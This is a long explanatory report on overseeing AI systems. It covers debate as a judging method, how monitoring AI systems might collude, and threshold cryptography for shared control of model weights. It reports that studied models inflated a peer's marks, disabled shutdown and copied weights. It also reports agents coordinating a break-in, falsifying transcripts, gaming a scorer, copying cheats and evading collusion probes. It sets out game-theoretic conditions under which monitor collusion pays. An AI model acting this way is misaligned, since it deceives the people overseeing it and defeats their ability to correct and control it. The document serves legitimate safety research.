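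In the experiments that supplied these votes, about 59% of people were right after the debate. A majority of three independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, so the people's errors may have been close to independent. The AI judges discussed earlier gained far less from voting than they would have if their errors were independent. Discussing the debate in a chat room did not make groups more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before talking and 62.2% after.

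Weighting votes by confidence works only if confident people tend to be right. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time. But in Liu and colleagues' study, people who gave one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

AI judges gained less from debate than people did. Five proprietary models answered between 85% and 93% of Carro and colleagues' questions correctly before the debate. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could be due to chance. Accuracy also fell for three small open models, including Gemma-3-4B, which dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

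To leave more room for correction, the researchers told the models what to believe about each subject, and the assigned belief was false in half the cases. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but it did little for the other three models. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if the argument was strong enough. Those that didn't may have been obeying the instruction to hold the assigned belief, so the result is weak evidence of how they would treat a belief of their own.

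Panels of AI judges were not significantly more accurate after the debate than before it, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority often gave in. In panels that did not have to agree, minority copies with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong one.

Mixing models from several companies reversed that tendency. Mixed panels of seven started at 61.3% accuracy and appeared to fall to 58.3% during the debate, then discussion raised them to 64.3%. About half of the gain from discussion therefore made up for the earlier loss. The researchers had also given the mixed judges different personas, so the variety of companies may not be what helped.

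### Why the results differ

The four studies asked different kinds of judge to do quite different things.

| Study | Questions | Judge | What the judge could check | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Mathematics | Smaller AI model | The working | The solution without a critique |
| Elasky and colleagues | Code and puzzles | Weaker AI model | The answer against the problem | A model defending its own answer |
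| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | People and AI models | Claims against general knowledge | The judge's earlier answer, and a model defending an assigned answer |
| Liu and colleagues | Detective stories | People | Only whether the arguments were consistent | The same debate without manipulation |

Much of the difference seems to depend on what the judge could check. In the theory, a debate narrows a dispute until it reaches something the judge can verify, such as one number on a list. A judge of mathematics or code can make similar checks. FAR.AI's *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that even in the older experiments with hidden stories, debaters could supply certified quotations. These gave the judge some facts to rely on. Liu and colleagues' readers had only two accounts of a story, without access to the story itself.

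Carro and colleagues' readers couldn't look anything up either, but the side defending the false claim sometimes had to deny things that many people know. In the debate about supersonic flight, that side had to argue that no airline had ever reliably flown faster than sound, and its opponent could mention Concorde. This may be why these readers did better than those who judged the detective stories.

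The critic's role also differed. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with the answer, so the judge could see from its choice whether a stronger model accepted that answer. Carro and colleagues assigned one debater to each answer, so the judge could learn only from the arguments. That test is harder and probably more realistic for an overseer who can't trust either debater.

Consultancy was easier for debate to beat in some experiments than in others. A consultant with an assigned answer defends a falsehood half the time, so a judge who knows nothing else can't expect to do better than chance. Elasky and colleagues' consultant defended the answer it had reached itself, which made consultancy harder to beat.

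Training may explain why studies disagree about whether extra rounds of debate help. Elasky and colleagues' debaters had not learned any tricks for winning, so there was little for a second round to expose. Replies helped when Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a weak judge, and more rounds helped when Gould and colleagues selected for answers the judge liked. One critique may be enough when a judge is giving a single verdict, but not when a model is learning to exploit that judge.

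### From mathematics problems to release decisions

Researchers test debate on mathematics, code and puzzles because these have answer keys, which let them measure whether debate works. But debate is most useful where there is no answer key. An example would be a company deciding whether to release the model that the hospital wants, with two AI systems arguing the case before its safety staff.

Parts of that decision resemble the experiments. The debaters might dispute whether a software repair closes a security hole or whether someone calculated a test score correctly. A critic can point to the faulty line for an engineer to inspect. The evidence supports using a critic for such questions, provided the company first tests it on cases with known answers. Those tests should show that the critic spots errors better than the judge does and that the judge checks the critic's claims.

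Safety staff can't settle whether the benefit to patients justifies a small chance of serious harm by checking a line in a file. The closest evidence comes from studies by Carro and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, in which people who read debates that nobody had manipulated were right 58% and about 51% of the time, respectively. Safety staff should do better because they would know the subject, have more time and be able to open the records, but they would also face debaters with more practice at persuasion.

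The gap in ability was also small in these experiments. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve two-thirds of the problems without help, while a person overseeing a much more capable system might solve almost none. The scoring was generous too, because a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was wrong. A safety review would need to catch such reasoning, since it could lead to a wrong answer later.

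None of the four studies trained debaters against human judges. Kenton and colleagues found that a model in training learns to exploit an AI judge without being prompted to, and Liu and colleagues found that people are susceptible to manipulative text that an AI system writes on request. A debater trained long enough against people would probably discover such techniques on its own. Before relying on human judges, a developer should train debaters against them on questions with known answers and check whether the judges' accuracy starts to fall while their approval keeps rising.

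The experiments also provide little evidence about rivals from different companies. Kenton et al., Elasky et al. and Carro et al. each had one model play both sides of a debate. Where the researchers trained the debaters, every vote one side won was a vote the other lost, so neither could gain by cooperating.

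## Could the overseers collude?

Unlike two debaters competing for one judge's vote, most overseers can gain from each other's success. If two monitors at the hospital both approve a harmful change to a patient's record, neither loses anything unless somebody finds out. They might even keep quiet deliberately if an alarm would get the overseen model shut down. The hospital would then be worse off than with one monitor it knew to be unreliable, because its staff would trust the double approval. Collusion differs from shared blind spots, where both monitors honestly miss the same thing.

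### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued since 2019 that designers can prevent collusion among AI systems, even very capable and untrustworthy ones. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he criticizes the tendency to picture "the AIs" as a single group facing humanity. A large task doesn't require AI systems to act as one group. Some could compete to propose plans, and others could look for faults in them. People would choose a plan, narrow agents would carry out the steps, and other systems would monitor the budget and report back.

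Any of these systems might try to deceive people. Drexler thinks that whether several could do it together depends on six conditions that a designer can influence.

| | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | How to get the harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Few actors | Many actors | Ask several systems for competing answers |
| Defectors | Plans that work if only some collude | Plans that one defector ruins | Use many critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
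| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Give proposers and critics conflicting objectives |
| Communication | Free contact between any pair | A few fixed channels | Connect only the components that need it |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that others can see | One-off decisions, mostly hidden | Use fixed models that keep no memory between questions |
| Knowledge | Common knowledge of all this | Ignorance of the wider situation | Give each system only what its task requires |

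Drexler points out that designers have ordinary reasons to want most of what the last column lists. Competition improves answers, and a model that stays the same between questions gives more stable results.

The argument is about question-answering systems, and it assumes that developers control what information those systems receive. The hospital's model works on live records all day and may remember what it did the day before, so it meets fewer of the conditions.

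The voting rule determines how many defectors it takes to stop collusion. If any one overseer can block an action, all of them must collude to get it through, but this rule also wrongly blocks the most actions.

### The children and the sociopaths

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think schemes like this fail once the systems are clever enough to matter. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine a city of sociopaths ruled in name by a few children. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children reward informers from a chest of treasure. This works until the sociopaths realise they can take the chest.

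On this view, misaligned systems with quite different goals would still share an interest in stopping people from building a superintelligence that serves them, because such a superintelligence would permanently end their own chances of taking control. The pressure to strike a deal would be greatest just as people were about to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that anyone can find a suitable monitor, since it would have to be smart enough to see through the other systems' tricks but not smart enough to be dangerous itself.

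The parable leaves out most of Drexler's conditions. Its sociopaths live in one city, talk freely and know exactly what is at stake. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that restrictions like Drexler's won't hold, since models trained separately can already exchange secret messages. Their argument about what happens next is weaker, because factions that all want to overthrow the children would still have to agree on how to divide the treasure, and each would need some reason to trust the others' promises.

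The reply seems right about rewards, though. No reward can secure the loyalty of a system that could take far more than anyone could offer it. Rewarding informers might work for systems that can't yet seize the rewards themselves, including any that a hospital would sensibly use, but it offers little reassurance about systems that can.

### When does betrayal pay?

Suppose two companies monitor each other's models, and each quietly ignores the other's faults. This silence is worth b to each company in every period. Either company can end the arrangement by exposing the other, which pays r once and nothing afterwards. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to the next period relative to this one. It is lower if the company is impatient or expects the arrangement to collapse. Staying silent for as long as possible is then worth

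b + bd + bd² + … = b / (1 − d)

and collusion lasts when b/(1 − d) is at least r. Rearranged, d must be at least 1 − b/r.

Suppose an overseer gains 1 per period by staying silent about the collusion, or 5 once by exposing it. Collusion can last only if d, the weight the overseer gives to next period's gains relative to this period's, is at least 0.8. If exposure brings 20, d must be at least 0.95. If the only thing that lowers d is the chance that an outsider discovers the collusion and ends it, collusion can last with up to a 20% chance of discovery per period in the first case, but only 5% in the second.

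The formula shows why several of Drexler's conditions might work. A one-off decision has no next period, so d is 0 and collusion is worthwhile only if b is at least r. A known last round has nearly the same effect. If r is larger than b, each company will betray the other in that round, so neither gains anything later by staying silent in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out collusion in every earlier round. The number of colluders also matters if they must share a fixed benefit. If they share 4 each period and the reward is 5, two colluders need a d of at least 0.6, four need 0.8 and eight need 0.9.

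The model describes when collusion can last, but not how it begins. Before they can collude, overseers must find one another and agree on what to ignore. The model also assumes that people believe an informer and can pay the reward, which the children in the parable eventually can't do.

Another assumption is that one overseer can betray while the other stays loyal. Two copies of the same model, given the same information, will probably make the same choice even without communicating. If n copies all report at once and there is one reward, each can expect r/n, and collusion now lasts when d is at least 1 − nb/r. With b = 1 and r = 5, two copies need a d of only 0.6, and five copies will collude even on a one-off decision.

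Adding overseers can make collusion harder if they decide separately, but easier if they decide alike. Giving every informer the full reward would remove this effect. But if the overseers are copies that share a goal and don't care which of them is rewarded, rewarding them for informing on each other may not work at all.

### Bribed supervisors

Overseers can also collude with whoever they are supposed to check. The economist Jean Tirole set out the standard model in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). An owner hires a supervisor to report on a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that would cost the worker money, so the worker is willing to pay the supervisor to hide it. The supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it.

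If hiding the evidence is worth 10 to the worker, the worker would pay a bribe of up to 10, so the owner must offer the supervisor at least 10 to report it. The owner can offer less if bribes are hard to deliver. If secrecy costs so much that only 60% of any bribe reaches the supervisor, the supervisor could receive at most 6, and a reward of 6 is enough. The owner could also reduce how much the worker loses from an honest report.

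Dividing the supervisor's job can make bribery more expensive. Suppose two supervisors each hold enough evidence to expose the worker, and the owner pays one reward to whoever reports first. To keep both quiet, the worker must pay each of them as much as the reward. If their silence is worth 10 to the worker, any reward above 5 makes the bribes cost more than they are worth. With four supervisors, any reward above 2.5 is enough.

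In *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort found that dividing oversight between two regulators can make corruption harder. A single regulator who knows everything about a firm knows how much its silence is worth and can demand a bribe to match. If two regulators each know only part, each must bargain with the firm without being sure what the other has found or reported. Corrupt deals are then harder to strike, and the government can spend less to deter them. This advantage is lost if the regulators pool their information and bargain as one.

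This supports giving AI overseers different evidence, which might also reduce their shared errors. But AI systems can sometimes fake evidence. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the agents' transcripts, though all the cases they saw were small tests. An operator who rewards reports without checking them may therefore reward false accusations.

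### Protecting a colleague

Some AI models have treated another model leniently without being offered anything in return. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight leading models routine tasks at a fictional company. Doing the task honestly would cause another AI system to be shut down. In one version, the model had to mark 20 of the other system's answers, and company policy was to shut down any system that scored below a threshold.

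Each of the eight models first read a summary of games it had supposedly played with another system. Nobody asked the models to protect that system, but all eight sometimes did, by inflating its marks, disabling the shutdown or copying its weights to another server. In some conditions they did so up to 99% of the time. They protected cooperative partners most, but also protected uncooperative ones.

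Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly acted in the open. Kahn (2026), reporting on an earlier version of the study in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, writes that the model refused the tasks, called the shutdown unethical and argued that its colleague deserved an appeal. An operator can at least see a refusal and give the job to someone else. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know why the models behaved as they did.

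*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, retested five of the models and found the same pattern in most scenarios, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job over a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the AI. They seem to have been reluctant to harm any colleague, which is less sinister than siding with other AIs against people but just as much of a problem in a monitor.

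The scenarios may also have encouraged the behaviour. Google DeepMind researchers examined earlier experiments in which models schemed to save themselves, and found that the scheming almost disappeared when the instructions stopped stressing the importance of the model's goal. Song replied that her team's instructions contained no such language. According to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same group, the instructions did tell the models that they should keep working until there was nothing left to do and that they needed no permission to complete the task. That may have nudged the models to take more initiative than the task required.

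The models had also read about their history with the other system and what a low score would do to it, which a monitor doesn't need to know. The researchers measured how much more often a model inflated marks than it did when the company's documents didn't mention shutdown. A hospital could therefore avoid much of this problem by not telling a monitor what its verdict will lead to. This is Drexler's condition about knowledge, and it is easy to apply. It may not work for long with a monitor that can guess the consequences.

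### Agents that were supposed to be alone

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a week of security tests in July 2026. No researcher had staged a scenario about loyalty. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared system, and around 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

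The behaviour of these agents bears on Drexler's conditions, although they were not overseers. There were many of them, and any one of them could have exposed the whole enterprise by telling a human, but none did. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance of complete silence would have been about six in a million. Either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or the agents were so alike that having many of them made exposure little more likely.

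Some of the few agents that considered reporting decided it wasn't their job. Others thought there was nobody to tell, though they didn't look for a way to report. A few took their concerns to the message board itself, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

The repeated-game formula doesn't describe these agents well. It predicts that an agent near the end of its run would stop helping, because it had no future benefits to protect, but some agents passed on their notes at that point. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of success to gather information for the group. METR saw little sign of agents taking the group's help without contributing, and only a few explicit trades. Restricting each agent to a single decision would probably not have stopped them from cooperating.

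The agents already shared the goal of passing tests that were often impossible to pass honestly. METR used software to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By that classification, 97 wanted information about the automatic scorer, while 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scorer. Training may also have contributed, since one researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in some other settings.

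Some agents dissented. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed. But more than 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack, including some that had noted it was outside their task.

OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine and could remove confidential material. More awkwardly, three people with six days on site could not read all the text, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to do much of the reading. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule that out.

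### Cheating by example

Misconduct can spread without any agreement. In Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The rules forbade tricks to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could read a record of their colleagues' work, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of those who saw that a colleague's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents without labels and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2%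 of the rest.

Persuasion does not seem to explain why agents copied the cheat. In one experiment, 53 of 84 agents cheated when the planted cheater also sent its teammates a message endorsing the cheat, and 54 of 84 cheated when it sent no message. The agents may have treated acceptance of the cheat as permission, or they may have learned from the example a method that worked. Both probably played a part, because agents copied the same cheat less often when the record labelled it as rejected, but many still copied it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated.

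The same thing could happen to overseers. If the hospital's second monitor sees the first approve doubtful changes and nobody objects, it may start approving them too. This is an extrapolation, since Vaid's agents were writing code, not judging it. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the first 14 of the 17 used a single OpenAI model.

Models differed greatly in this respect. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Choosing a monitor from another company seems to do little to reduce shared errors, but it might do more to reduce shared temptations. Still, a company's name isn't a safe basis for choosing a monitor. Vaid cites another 2026 study, in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

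### Conspiracy, imitation or habit?

Two monitors that both approve a harmful action might be conspiring, copying each other or following the same habit, and each cause has a different remedy.

| Cause | What would reveal it | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate collusion | Verdicts change when overseers learn who benefits, or that nobody is watching | Rewards for reporting, no shared history |
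| Imitation | Verdicts change after overseers see each other's work | Hiding each verdict until all are in |
| Shared habit | Overseers that have never had contact act alike | A different model or different training |

Vaid's results mostly show imitation. Potter and colleagues' models acted alone, so they can't have been conspiring, but many acted deliberately. In 99% of its misaligned transcripts from the replication, one model, Kimi K2.5, acknowledged a conflict with the instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. The agents in the Hugging Face incident shared a model and a goal, learned methods from one another and divided up the work.

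Overseers can also reach a collusive result without making an agreement or exchanging messages. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents running on DeepSeek-R1 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market and tended to keep them above the competitive level, even when told not to collude. The researchers could also steer the agents towards high or low prices, and another model couldn't detect this in the agents' written reasoning.

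A small, repetitive pricing game may make collusion unusually easy, but according to the paper, real markets should make it easier still because they have stable competitors and predictable seasons. The more important difference for overseers is that high prices benefited the firms the agents worked for, so the experiment doesn't show that monitors would coordinate against their own operator. It does suggest that banning messages isn't enough if overseers can watch one another's decisions over many rounds.

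Since conversations may reveal nothing, researchers have tried to detect collusion from a model's internal activity, using probes like those that look for false claims. Early results were almost perfect, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, traced this to the design of the tests. Every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction.

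Mohsin and Rahman set up committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case and then voted. They secretly instructed some agents to push for the worse option, and some of those agents refused. The researchers scored each detector by how often it ranked a random colluder as more suspicious than a random refuser, so guessing would score 50%. One published detector scored 46%. The researchers' own best probe scored 100%, but only 61% once they removed the instruction from the model's input. Reading the discussion was not a reliable alternative, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the worse option before the vote.

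The decision to collude does seem to leave some trace inside the model. When agents with identical instructions chose freely whether to collude, a probe trained on their choices scored 73%. With false alarms limited to 1% of honest cases, it caught 45% of the attempts. Probes scored 99.5% when the researchers had trained the collusive goal into the weights, though they may have been detecting some other effect of that training. On this evidence, probes are more useful against collusion that someone has secretly instructed or trained the overseers to carry out than against collusion that nobody ordered.

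### Remedies from competition law

Governments have long broken up price-fixing cartels, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* examines which of their methods would work on AI agents.

The most famous is leniency, which lets the first member to confess escape punishment. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. In the repeated-game formula, leniency raises r, the reward for exposing the others. A developer could similarly train monitors to expect a reward for the first accurate report of collusion.

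The punishment half of the bargain is harder to copy. A developer can restart a punished agent, or change it slightly and give it a new name. It may be impossible to tell which agent, or which part of its training, caused the trouble. Rewards also have little effect on copies that all decide alike. And if a monitor keeps quiet because it doesn't want to get another system shut down, a bigger reward may not help. The monitor might be more willing to report if the other system would usually be repaired instead. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows Tirole's advice to reduce what the accused stands to lose.

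Regulators also rotate their staff so that inspectors don't grow too close to the firms they inspect. For an AI monitor, this could mean clearing its memory or replacing it regularly. Some of Vaid's agents saw an accepted cheat and then, in the same conversation, got a new problem with a clean record. They cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to that baseline. Rotation removes relationships and bad examples, but it doesn't fix a habit that the replacement shares.

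Limiting what participants know about each other's actions is another standard way to discourage collusion. Auctioneers use sealed bids so that a cartel member can undercut the others without their noticing in time. The hospital could likewise have each monitor submit its verdict before seeing the others'. This would prevent monitors from copying each other and make it harder for one to check that another had kept its side of a bargain.

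But cutting off communication also stops honest overseers from warning the others. When one of Vaid's agents warned its teammates that the test was faulty and reminded them of the rule, the number who cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In a separate experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when they received no warning, 12 when they received one and 2 when they received two. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In that case 82% cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label.

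A sensible compromise would be to keep monitors from talking to each other but let each one report directly to a person, who could check a warning and pass it on before anything was approved. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had no obvious way to do this. They also had a channel that OpenAI hadn't intended, so a developer should test whether its monitors are actually isolated rather than rely on the design.

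Competition authorities sometimes encourage new firms to enter a market. In France, three mobile operators had avoided selling cheap plans until a fourth entered in 2012 and forced them to start. Adding a monitor from outside an established group might have a similar effect, if it was good enough and really different from the others. With so few leading developers, such a monitor may be hard to find.

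Inspectors could also pose as conspirators. Suppose that silence is worth 1 per period and d is 0.9, so that a successful conspiracy is worth 10, and that reporting an invitation is worth 5. If half of all invitations come from inspectors, accepting one is worth 5 on average, the same as reporting it. If more than half do, a self-interested overseer should report every invitation.

The invitations would have to be convincing. In the follow-up to Potter and colleagues' study, the researchers used a fake file in place of another model's weights. In 16 runs, the agents looked closely enough to find that the file was almost all zeros, and in two of those they also found the program disguising its size.

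## How can several parties hold the keys to one AI system?

Overseers who refuse to collude still need a way to block what they object to. A divided key gives them one, because whatever it protects stays locked until enough holders agree. Cryptographers worked out how to divide a key decades ago, but controlling what happens after the holders use it is much harder.

### A secret on a line

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) uses a puzzle to show that ordinary padlocks are impractical for sharing access among a large group. Eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open together but no five can. For every possible group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open, so the cabinet would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

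The cryptographer Adi Shamir used a line on a graph instead. The secret is the line's height at zero, and each holder has a different point further along. Any two holders can recover the secret because two points determine a straight line, but one holder can't, because countless lines pass through a single point.

Suppose the secret is 7 and there are three holders. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line's values are 10, 13 and 16, so the three key shares are 10, 2 and 5.

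When the first two holders meet, they see that one step along the line goes from 10 to 2. That is a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11, so one step back from the first share is 10 − 3 = 7.

The first holder learns nothing about the secret from the 10 alone. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Each secret fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely. No amount of computing power changes this. The scheme uses remainders because with ordinary whole numbers and an upward slope, the holder would know that the secret was less than 10.

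A rule that requires three holders uses a parabola, because it takes three points to determine one, and higher thresholds use more complicated curves. A real key is a number nearly 80 digits long. A developer would encrypt the weights, which can fill terabytes, with one such key and then divide only the key.

The holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret, by moving to another line that starts at 7. On the line 7 + 5x, the new shares are 1, 6 and 0. A thief who stole the first holder's old share, 10, and later the second holder's new one, 6, would calculate the secret as 3 instead of 7. Regular replacement therefore stops thieves from combining shares stolen years apart.

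Some holders can have more shares than others. In Shamir's example, signing a company's cheques takes three shares. Each executive has one, each vice-president two and the president three, so the president can sign alone. A rule that requires three shares may therefore leave one person in full control.

### What the key unlocks

The hospital, the developer of its model, a regulator, an independent evaluator and a rival developer might jointly hold a key to that model. The key could be needed to access the stored weights, or to run, change or stop the model.

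Stored weights are the simplest case. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a format for encrypted model files that a thief can't use without the key. The design relies on a trustworthy server to hand out keys, and secret sharing could remove the need to trust a single server.

But when enough holders combine their shares, some machine ends up with the whole key and then the unlocked weights. Whoever controls that machine can copy both and never has to ask the holders again. Secret sharing therefore works for a backup, or for a model that everyone has agreed to put away, but not for the hospital's model, which has to run all day.

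Threshold signatures let the holders of key shares sign a message without rebuilding the key. A digital signature proves that the owner of a key approved a particular message, such as "run version 12 until Friday". In a threshold scheme, each holder uses its share to make part of the signature, and a set number of parts combine into a complete signature.

The line above shows how two holders can sign a message without reassembling the key. The secret is twice the first share minus the second, since 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Suppose the message is the number 4 and signing it means multiplying it by the key. The signature should then be 7 × 4 = 28, which is 6 modulo 11. The first holder computes 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, which is 3 modulo 11, and the second computes −2 × 4 = −8, which is also 3. They add these results to get 6, and neither holder has to reveal a share or reconstruct the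 key. This toy version is insecure because anyone can undo the multiplication to find the key, so real schemes do the same calculations in a form that is impractical to reverse.

Key holders can approve a single instruction by signing it, whereas unlocking the file allows any instruction. But signatures only work if the machine checks them, and whoever runs the machine can delete that check.

Secure hardware enclaves address this weakness. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program running inside. Each holder would check that statement before sending its key share directly into the enclave. The enclave would rebuild the key, unlock the weights and run only the instructions that the holders had signed. Everyone must then trust the chip's manufacturer, which could forge those statements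 and trick the holders into giving it the key.

Enclaves on the chips that run large AI models became possible only in 2023, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. The paper adds that a developer's weights are only as safe as its least secure chip and data centre. Experts whom RAND interviewed for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) agreed overwhelmingly that enclaves were the right next step, but RAND judged them not yet ready for everyday use. Enclaves still needed work two years later. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security, and enclaves ranked fourth. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth.

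A lock inside the model would be a second line of defence. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) discusses models trained to work only on inputs that someone has transformed with a secret key. If a copy got out of its enclave, it would be of little use without that key.

None of this prevents people from misusing a model without taking its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a password-like access key and were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so even perfect protection of the weights file would have made no difference.

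Key holders can stop a model if its permission to run expires unless they renew it. Suppose the hospital's model runs only while it has a current signature from three of the five holders. Any three can then halt it without the developer's help by declining to renew, as long as the machine running the model checks the signatures. Governments can also stop a model without any key, if the company obeys their order. In June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended access for all customers, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

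### Choosing k

Suppose that each of five holders has a 5% chance of falling under an attacker's control, through bribery, hacking or theft, and a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the attacker succeeds by controlling three, four or five holders. The chance of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The group gets stuck if three or more holders are unavailable, and the same sum with 10% in place of 5% gives 0.86%. The other rules work out as follows:

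| Rule | Attacker controls enough holders | Too few holders available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

A 4-of-5 rule might suit a model in storage, because the theft of its weights can't be reversed and a delay is usually tolerable. It would be a poor choice for approving urgent repairs to a model that doctors are using. Adding holders can reduce both the risk that an attacker succeeds and the risk that the group gets stuck. Under a 4-of-7 rule, the attacker succeeds 0.02% of the time and the group gets stuck 0.27% of the time.

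All these figures assume that the holders fail independently. If there is also a 1% chance that one attack captures all of them, perhaps through software they all use, the risk under 3-of-5 rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Under 5-of-5 it rises from almost nothing to 1%, and no choice of k can bring it lower, because the attack captures every holder.

The table also assumes that an attacker wants to use the key. An attacker could instead block the group by making captured holders refuse to sign. If those refusals are counted as absences, the chance of getting stuck under 3-of-5 rises from 0.86% to 2.4%.

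These absences are more disruptive when permission expires. If three of five holders must sign every week, and absences in one week don't affect the next, there is a 36% chance that at least one renewal in a year will fail. With quarterly renewals the chance is only 3.4%, but holders who want to stop the model may have to wait three months. Requesting signatures well before the old ones expire gives absent holders time to return and sign.

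### Two-party control in AI companies

In July 2023 Anthropic proposed "two-party control" for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying the most advanced models. No employee would have standing access. Anyone who needed to use a system would ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason.

By 2025 Anthropic had introduced a two-person rule for access to model weights. An employee identifies themselves with a physical security key, states a reason and gets a second person's approval, and the access later expires automatically. The system as described relies on software to enforce the rule rather than on a key divided between people, so people who could change the software might be able to get around it.

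Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving people access only if they need it and only for as long as they need it. The third of RAND's five security levels, meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, includes approval by several people. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

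RAND's fifth security level, meant to withstand top-priority attacks by the most capable states, forbids any backup method of recovering a lost key. This closes a back door, but losing too many key shares could make the model permanently unrecoverable. In 2024, RAND considered the level unattainable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since drafted a standard for reaching it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

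Two-party control makes it harder to steal weights through one hijacked account, but it offers less protection against insiders. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says its protections do not cover "sophisticated insiders", a category that includes anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process weights. Those are the people whose requests the second employee is supposed to check. *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security* argues that the company's definition of insiders leaves out staff at Amazon and Google with access to machines that process the weights.

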